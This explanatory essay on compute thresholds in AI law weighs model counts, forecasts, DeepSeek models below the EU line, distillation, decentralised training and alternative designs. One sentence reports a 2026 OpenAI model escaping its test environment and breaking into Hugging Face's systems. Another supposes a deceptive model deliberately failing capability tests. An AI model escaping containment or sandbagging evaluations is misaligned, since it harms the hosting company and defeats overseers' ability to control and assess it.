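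The list stops in mid-2025, so it omits models from the past year and a half. Epoch AI also rates only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, and eight have no numerical estimate. Six are within 20 percent of the threshold, where a small error would put them on the other side. Far more models exceed 10^23, the level at which the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts that number at 324 or more.

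For later years there are forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, made theirs in April 2025, in three steps:

1. They projected the compute available for all AI work, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year.
2. They assigned 40 percent of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one took about 90 percent.

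They ran this calculation a thousand times with different growth rates and different shares for the largest training run. The table gives the median results, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The first two columns of results are running totals, and the last counts only new models.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
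| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

In the median forecast, the number of models above the EU threshold grows faster each year, with 32 added in 2026 and 48 in 2028. Epoch AI's count of 33 in mid-2025 roughly fits the forecast rise from 24 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, but half a year is a short test. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and all of them fell within the 90 percent interval. They had used the same years to build the model, however, which weakens this support.

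Epoch AI made its own forecast in May 2025, starting from investment in the largest training run. It predicted that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a pessimistic scenario for AI investment and 80 in an optimistic one. The central figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, although both forecasts rely on the same database. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, which is consistent with both forecasts.

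The counts in the last column of the table are much steadier. If a rule covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run, the cutoff would rise with that run, and the rule would catch 14 to 16 new models a year. In mid-2025, when Grok-3 was the largest run on Epoch AI's list, the cutoff would have been 4.6 × 10^25, which only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates reach. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a rule, but a model would drop out because someone else had trained a larger one, even though the model itself was no safer than before.

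None of these counts shows how many models are regulated. Kumar and Manning point out that EU rules don't apply to a model available only in China, for example. The rules may also miss large unreleased models. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is therefore debatable whether the Act's duties applied to the escaped model, however much compute went into it.

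### Capable models below the line

The first widely noticed miss was DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In a post to an Italian mailing list, *DeepSeek fa sballare l'AI Act*, Attardi (2025) put its training compute at 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model from the same year, is more than eleven times as high.

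In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training in reasoning. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, R1 reached the top five on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the answers they prefer. Users liked R1 partly because it displayed its reasoning, but Bruegel adds that it also did well on more objective tests. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that DeepSeek's success had led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold.

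DeepSeek's models of 2026 are better documented. They are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only a small part of the network works on each token, so the usual rule of thumb applies to the active parameters and not to the total. The company's September 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network, of which up to 16 billion are active at a time. It learned from 45 trillion tokens:

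6 × (16 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The same calculation works for the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the previous generation.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute before post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

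These figures cover pretraining, the main training run, but not the refinement that follows. V4-Pro was 3 percent short of the EU threshold after pretraining, and refinement probably made it exceed the threshold. V4.1-Flash would have exceeded it only if DeepSeek had used more compute for refinement than for pretraining.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning when it is given more time, but it does worse than V4-Pro on knowledge and on the hardest multi-step tasks. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches the leading closed models on standard tests of agents, which are models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. But the company says V4.1-Flash does worse than much larger models on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge, and worse than the big closed models at working with images.

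The scientific gap matters more because some of the dangers that worry legislators, such as help with designing a pathogen, are closer to expert knowledge than to everyday office work. Even without that gap, high scores would not prove that the model was dangerous.

Whether V4.1-Flash counts as a miss depends on what the threshold is for. It is almost certainly more capable than the 2023 models that passed 10^25, so a threshold meant to catch every model at least that capable has missed it. If the threshold is only meant to catch the frontier models of late 2026, leaving out a model with these gaps is easier to defend.

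### Weak models above the line

A threshold can also catch a model that is not especially capable. The start-up Inflection reported in 2023 that it had trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP, which is right at the EU threshold and about four times the compute used to train V4-Flash. Epoch AI treats Inflection-2's scores as among the lowest to expect from a model trained with this much compute, and used them to decide which other models to investigate.

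Metabrain, a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco, may be another false alarm. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations, based on its parameter count and the amount of training data, which don't show how well it works.

Another problem is that models trained with the same amount of compute can pose quite different risks. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3 were trained with more than 10^25 operations, because people preferred their videos to those of a Meta model trained with slightly less than that. A large video model could therefore fall into the EU's systemic-risk category. It could produce convincing fake footage, but it could not plan a cyberattack.

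These models are false alarms in the sense that their capabilities give little reason for special attention, but nobody has shown that any of them is harmless.

### What the total counts and leaves out

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the compute that went into a model, according to a 2025 essay by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI. Developers have since put much more effort into other ways of making models more capable, and a compute total captures some of these better than others.

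In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, developers have a model attempt many problems and reward it for good answers. Most reasoning models learn their skills this way. The EU, California and New York all count the computing operations used in this stage toward their thresholds, but they give every operation the same weight, even though one used for reinforcement learning can add far more capability than one used for further pretraining.

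The essay compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of difficult science questions and 50 percent on hard mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77 percent and 95 percent. The extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Some of the gain came from that training, and some from letting o1 think for longer when it answers.

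DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, is a cleaner example. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 percent to 71 percent during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as V3's pretraining. Adding that fifth to Attardi's figure for V3 gives about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the EU threshold of 10^25.

This gap in the measure may shrink. The essay estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, so this training could soon make up most of the total and would then push developers over the threshold. However, developers also train separate "reward models" to judge the answers, and the essay notes that legal totals leave these out. OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but nobody has measured how much capability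 reward models add per operation.

**Distillation** trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, and the larger model's compute doesn't count toward the smaller model's total. In the standard example, DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, kept 97 percent of the performance of the model it imitated and took 3 percent of the compute to train. Modern chatbots do much harder work, so the ratio may not hold for them, but leading developers now distil models routinely. Meta trained the smaller members of its Llama 4 family with the help of a much larger one, Behemoth, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.2 × 10^25 operations to train.

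A government that instead counted all of the large model's compute would place a tiny model above the threshold even if it had learned very little from the large one. The right share to count depends on how much ability passed from the large model to the small one, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models. The EU total includes the compute used to generate this text, while Biden's executive order left it out. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The essay calls this an extreme case, so the choice between the two rules would change most models' totals by less. Neither rule accounts for the quality of the text. Phi-4 learned from the output of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, but phi-4's total excludes the compute used to train GPT-4o to the point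 where its output was useful for training.

Models now also help prepare training material in less visible ways. The Chinese developer Moonshot used models to invent practice tasks for Kimi K2, complete with software tools and marking schemes. Other developers use models to filter data or add worked steps to mathematics problems. It is hard to say how much of the compute used for this work counts as training compute.

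Compute used after training doesn't count toward the thresholds. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. More concretely, DeepSeek reports that with extra thinking time, V4-Flash matches the reasoning results of V4-Pro, which took nearly four times as much compute to pretrain. V4-Flash still trails V4-Pro in knowledge.

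Tools also make models more capable. Claude Code, for example, gives Anthropic's models access to files and other software, which makes them much better at programming without more training. A law that sets thresholds only for the model itself will treat it the same with and without such tools.

A threshold low enough to cover every small model distilled from a strong one would also cover many models of the same size trained on ordinary web pages.

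### Training spread across several sites

Developers can also split a training run between data centres, a practice usually called decentralised training. A run of 10^26 operations split between five sites still counts as 10^26 operations under the law, but it is harder for anyone outside the company to notice.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, says companies have ordinary reasons to split a training run across sites. A single site may not get enough electricity, and universities could pool their small clusters. But a government that relies on data centres to report large customers would see only part of the run at each centre. The author did not expect leading American companies to hide their training this way and worried more about other developers. The engineering is hard because the chips must keep exchanging updates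 to the model over long distances.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews how an outsider might detect training. In cooperative data centres, software can tell AI training from other work with about 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. It is less accurate when the training is spread across several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to disguise the work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing cluster but can't by themselves distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but they might take up to four years to develop and another four to become common.

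Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on reported compute, even for training at a single site. Decentralised training makes this weakness worse.

### Does compute still rank models?

The data needed to tell which models the thresholds catch have become scarcer as the question has become more important. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiled records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed one from 2026. Only seven of the 62 had both a compute estimate and a result on a widely used measure of the length of tasks an AI agent can complete.

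The estimates that do exist can be far off. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes its "confident" estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

Some of the figures also can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch AI estimated them from benchmark scores. It fitted curves to models whose compute was known, then read off the compute typical of a given score. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

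An average error of 2.2 is fairly small when training runs range over several orders of magnitude. It suggests that compute and scores were closely related among models of similar age and efficiency. But Epoch AI left the least efficient models out of the curves. It also did not apply the method to reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier, because their scores may relate to training compute differently.

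Within a single year, then, compute is a reasonable guide to broad tiers. A model trained with 10^26 operations will nearly always be more capable than one trained with 10^23. It is a poor guide to the order of the leaders. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year:

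0.2 ÷ 0.55 × 12 ≈ 4.4 months

When the leading developers are only months apart, a better training method can easily outweigh several times more compute. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

Training compute is not a reliable way to rank models by capability when they were released years apart. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) compared the capability of 757 models with their release dates and found a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean that every newer model was better than every older one. Training runs also grew over the period, so release dates alone do not explain the correlation. But a newer model can be much better than an older one with much less compute. V4-Flash took about an eighth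 of the pretraining compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, and it matches reasoning models released more than two and a half years after GPT-4. A ranking by compute would still put GPT-4 above V4-Flash, and the AI Act would presume that GPT-4, but not V4-Flash, poses a systemic risk.

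## The case for keeping, revising or replacing compute thresholds

Experts on both sides accept that training compute is a crude proxy for danger. They disagree about whether it is good enough to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and about what governments should use instead if it isn't.

### Hooker's case against fixed numbers

The most detailed criticism came from Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her central argument is that a fixed number works well when the distribution it divides stays much the same. Doctors can use one figure for low birth weight because babies will weigh about the same in ten years. But the relationship between compute and performance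 changes so fast that any fixed compute threshold will soon be set at the wrong level.

Legislators also had no good way to choose the number. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but nobody can reliably predict which skills a model with a given loss will have. Some skills, such as writing code, have improved fairly smoothly with compute, while others have improved erratically. Researchers often fit the curves relating skills to compute using fewer than 100 models. No government explained why it had picked 10^25 or 10^26.

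Biden's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models shows how compute thresholds can fail. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, although Hooker saw no sign that it was much riskier than earlier models. The order also covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping that data below half of the total.

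Some of Hooker's evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. For example, Aya 23, which Hooker helped build, beats the older BLOOM with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute Aya 23 saved. DeepSeek's 2026 models, whose compute is easier to estimate, support the argument better.

Hooker's employer, Cohere, had a stake in the outcome. In *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, Cohere asked governments to consider thresholds that adjust over time. But it is not obvious which rule would have suited the company. Its Command R model had only 35 billion parameters and was probably well below both thresholds, whereas the replacement Hooker proposed could have covered a small model that performed very well.

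That replacement would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, possibly including compute, and give extra scrutiny to the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60 percent of the median, so the threshold moves with incomes. Regulators would have new models to examine regularly and could build up expertise. The index could also include tests for a particular danger, such as whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

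A percentile also has problems. The number of models it covers depends on which models are counted. Five percent would be two models if only 40 large ones were counted, but 100 if 2,000 models of all sizes were. A developer could not be sure before training whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what everyone else released. And the regulator would examine the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or half were dangerous.

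According to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*, Hooker has since left Cohere and published a second essay, *On the slow death of scaling*. Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026) says the essay again describes small models that outperform much larger ones, and adds that leading laboratories now combine their models with older kinds of software that run on ordinary processors. If so, training compute will account for a shrinking share of what these systems can do.

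### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but misjudged the thresholds' purpose. They see compute as the first of two stages. A company that crosses the threshold should have to tell the government about its model and test it properly, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. The company might have to take precautions at first, such as guarding the model against theft, but should be able to drop them if the tests find little danger.

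This reply is strong on false alarms. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer loses some time and money, and the second stage clears the model. The reply is weaker on dangerous models below the threshold, because they never reach the second stage.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by the legal researcher Matteo Pistillo and others, also treats the threshold as a filter and insists on a mechanism for updating it. Hooker takes the unpredictable appearance of new skills as evidence that nobody knows where to put the threshold, but Pistillo and colleagues see it as a reason to look closely at any model larger than those before it. For example, early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic, until models trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP suddenly could. Some researchers think such jumps are an illusion created by tests that give no credit for a nearly correct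 answer. Pistillo and colleagues reply that being nearly right often doesn't count in practice, since a self-driving car either crashes or it doesn't.

The article also suggests a use for compute that needs no threshold. A court could treat a very large training run as evidence that the developer should have foreseen a harm.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended using compute thresholds as a filter soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. It proposed a threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below that expected for GPT-5. Companies would test every model above it for dangerous skills, and if they found none, the government would raise the threshold for the next generation. Newsom had questioned whether regulation should be based on compute at all, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure as SB 1047.

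Some of the defenders' technical advice has become outdated. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later refinement used little compute and developers did it too often to measure it each time. They also doubted that refinement could improve a model as much as several generations of growth in compute. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, weeks after Heim and Koessler last revised their paper, and training in reasoning has since become much more important. The EU's decision to count later stages of training now looks wiser than counting only pretraining.

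According to Caputo (2025), while pretraining drove progress, a regulator could estimate roughly what the next model could do from the resources that went into it, and could watch the few companies that had enough of them. Caputo saw growing evidence that this period was ending. Pistillo and Villalobos took up the problem in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). According to Ansari, the loopholes they discuss include distillation, the reuse of existing models and long computation at the time of use.

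Heim and Koessler also propose that regulators check at least every couple of months whether the threshold still makes sense. The EU's law sets no date for a review.

### Two automatic corrections

A law could include a formula that adjusts the threshold, so it wouldn't depend on officials to update the number. An efficiency-indexed threshold falls as algorithms improve, to keep matching the same level of capability. A frontier-relative threshold rises with the largest training run, to keep covering the leaders.

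Suppose three countries each adopt a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at a time when the largest run takes 10^27. One country never changes the number. The second divides it each year by the gain in efficiency, and the third sets it at a tenth of the largest run. Assume that efficiency improves threefold a year and that the largest run grows fourfold. After two years the second country's threshold is

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

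and the third country's is

(10^27 × 4^2) ÷ 10 = 1.6 × 10^27

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Efficiency-indexed threshold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Frontier-relative threshold | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

The two corrected thresholds started at the same number and now differ by a factor of 144. They moved in opposite directions because one is meant to track a fixed level of capability and the other to track the frontier.

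Two models released at the end of the second year show how thresholds can exempt capable models. The first took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Because algorithms are now nine times as efficient, it is about as capable as a model that took 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, which all three countries would have covered. Now only the country with the efficiency-indexed threshold covers it. The second took 10^27 FLOP. Matching it at the start would have taken about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the largest run of that time. The country with the frontier-relative threshold exempts it because a competitor has trained a model with sixteen times as much compute.

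**Indexing the threshold to efficiency** corrects drift, but someone has to measure how fast efficiency improves. If it improves tenfold a year, the second country's threshold would fall to 10^24 after two years. If it improves sixtyfold a year, the threshold would fall to 2.8 × 10^22. A government institute could estimate the rate by comparing models of different ages, but it would have to work with the same poor data as the researchers who have tried.

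Another version would keep the threshold fixed and adjust each model's compute for the quality of its algorithms, producing a figure researchers call effective compute. If a new model performs as well as an older method would have with four times the compute, its effective compute is four times the actual figure. Heim and Koessler advise against writing this into law for now. There is no agreement on which performance test to use or when to apply it, and usually only the developer has the data. They think effective compute could eventually become a standard statistic like GDP per person.

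Either version would cover smaller and smaller developers. At 2024 prices, a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $8 million, which many start-ups could afford. An index could also go out of date. One based on tests of models that answer immediately would leave out what models gain from thinking for longer. And if society got better at defending itself against a given capability, the threshold would keep falling for no good reason.

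**A threshold relative to the frontier** keeps the number of regulated models manageable. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models above any fixed threshold could overwhelm regulators. Heim and Koessler describe versions that follow the largest run exactly or stay a factor of ten below it. The developer of the largest run would have to disclose how much compute it used, and the government would have to publish a figure based on it so that other developers could tell whether they were covered. Closed developers had mostly stopped publishing compute figures by 2026, so the law would need to require disclosure.

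This design allows the danger from models below the threshold to grow. It also lets one company's decision change everyone else's duties, as the escalator clause of 1936 let one country's battleships raise the limit for others. It would go out of date if the largest runs no longer produced the most capable models. A company could raise the threshold by using an enormous amount of compute on a mediocre model, which would exempt better models trained with less.

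Cheaper chips complicate both designs. The EU's law lists more efficient hardware among the reasons to change its threshold, but Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips only let more developers build a model of a given size and do not make that model more dangerous. A government that raises its threshold for this reason saves companies and officials some work but accepts more risk.

### Testing what models can do

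Regulators care about training compute only as a sign of a model's abilities, so they could test those abilities directly. A test can reveal skills that a small model has learned from a stronger one. Testers can also give the model tools and let it run for a long time on each task, as a determined user would.

The leading companies already use capability thresholds to some extent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks that call for stronger security and tighter release controls once a model reaches a defined level of capability.

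A law built on such tests is harder to enforce than a company policy. Heim and Koessler warn that a regulator who wants to check a result may have to repeat the test, and few regulators have the staff to do so. Detailed results could also reveal a company's technical progress to its rivals. Developers might choose the tests that suit them, and a sufficiently deceptive model might do badly on them on purpose.

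In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that if a company comes under the law only when someone finds a dangerous property in its model, the company has a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on these companies for most of what it knows about the dangers.

Another argument for keeping compute thresholds is cost. Transformer argues that without a compute filter, every new model would need expensive safety tests, even though most were never likely to be dangerous. Unlike large companies, many start-ups could not afford this. Regulators could reduce the cost by giving most models a quick automated test and saving the expensive tests for those that did well, but quick tests are also the easiest to game.

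As a compromise for models like o1, Transformer suggests covering any model with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Versions of SB 1047 had such a clause. Transformer concedes that this is "a bit of a fudge". Somebody still has to decide what counts as similar, as the European Commission must when it designates a model below its threshold.

Tests go out of date too. As scores rise, old tests become less useful for telling models apart, and a new danger may not have a test yet. Even a sound result can become outdated, because a model may later succeed at a task it once failed if someone finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to new software, even though its parameters haven't changed.

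### Regulating developers instead of models

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in 2024 that as compute gets cheaper, the government has to raise any compute threshold to spare small companies. But he said a higher threshold would exempt models that better algorithms have made as capable as those the original threshold was meant to cover. He thought thresholds were acceptable as a temporary way to get a few large companies talking to the government, but not as the basis for a lasting law.

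In 2025, before Ball joined the White House's science office, he and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative. They would regulate companies that spend a lot on advanced AI research and development, regardless of which models they train. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on this work in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute.

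Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug changes little once a factory has made it. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Rules about individual AI models would not cover several dangers. A foreign spy might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a company's models. A company might also combine hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, into one powerful system.

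This approach also avoids difficult questions about what to count. If a training run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count towards the total? If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, does the law cover a later model that uses the design but stays below the threshold? American states could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

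A spending threshold also has gaps. A company that spends $200 million a year could distil a dangerous model and remain exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that frontier development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American companies do it. That answer works well if the government mainly wants to watch new dangers emerge at the frontier, but less well if it also wants to know when those dangers reach smaller companies. Transformer adds that spending on a model tracks its performance even less closely than training compute does.

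Accountants would measure the spending. Companies already keep spending records and auditors already check them, but someone would have to decide which projects count. The sample text covers work on models meant to match or surpass "typical human cognition", a phrase open to much dispute. A company might also try to divide its spending among several affiliates.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the figure to need changing less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. That seems right, but a spending figure can go out of date in the same two ways as a compute threshold. If a company's budget doubles every year, it will grow from $250 million to $1 billion in two years without the company getting any closer to the frontier. And if the cost of building a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, work that cost $1 billion will cost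 about $110 million two years later.

California's SB 53, which uses both a compute threshold and a revenue test, is partly a compromise between the two approaches. An article in Lawfare describes a later proposal, being considered within the US government, for an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Companies could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the courts. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body or that the body's rules would stifle the industry. The body would still need a definition of a frontier developer.

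### A low international ceiling

All of these designs are triggers, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a ceiling. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty sets two main thresholds. The last column of the table below shows how long a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed.

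| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | no approval needed | up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | advance approval and monitoring | up to two years |
| above 10^24 FLOP | prohibited | more than two years |

Any group of more than 16 chips would have to be in a monitored building. That limit was chosen so that a developer with only unmonitored chips would need two years to reach the ceiling. For runs in the middle band, a government would have to hand over the training code, give inspectors access to the data and estimate the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run.

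The ceiling is below the compute used to train models already on the market, such as DeepSeek's R1. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty of 1922 as a precedent because it also set limits that existing and planned ships exceeded. They caution that precedents show only that such an agreement is possible, not that it would work.

People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Chips can do more operations per second when they use shorter numbers, so the draft treaty would close a loophole by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

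The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the drafters chose their numbers. They would rather limit capability directly, but by the time anyone could test a dangerous model, it might be too late to contain it. They admit that nobody knows how much compute would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. They also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, during which better algorithms would make a 10^24 FLOP training run more powerful.

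This ceiling would go out of date faster than any trigger if research continued freely. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a model that needed 10^24 FLOP at the start would need only 10^22 after about four years:

ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to train a restricted model until anyone could train it without approval. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, this would take two years. The draft therefore also restricts research on better algorithms, and would allow training runs in the middle band to use only techniques on an approved list. The naval treaties never tried to stop navies from finding better ways to use the tonnage they were allowed. But governments would find algorithm research much harder to monitor than large groups of chips. The draft's limits on training also do not apply to methods such as prompting, which improve a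 model's results without changing its parameters.

The draft also lets the head of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. The change would then lapse unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, agreed to keep it. Thresholds could therefore change faster than in the EU, but either government could prevent a lower ceiling from lasting beyond the 30 days.

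Lowering the threshold would help only up to a point. *The Closing Window* warns that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, governments would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, controlling compute would no longer work. A dangerous model that already existed would be a separate problem, because it could run on far fewer chips than it took to train, and no country could prove to the others that it had deleted every copy.

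Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. They also accept that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt it. Hooker's complaint that nobody has justified the numbers applies more strongly to the treaty than to the EU's law, because the treaty would ban models above its threshold instead of requiring tests. The drafters answer that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a cautious guess. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller, or who doubts that countries would comply, has much less reason to accept these sacrifices.
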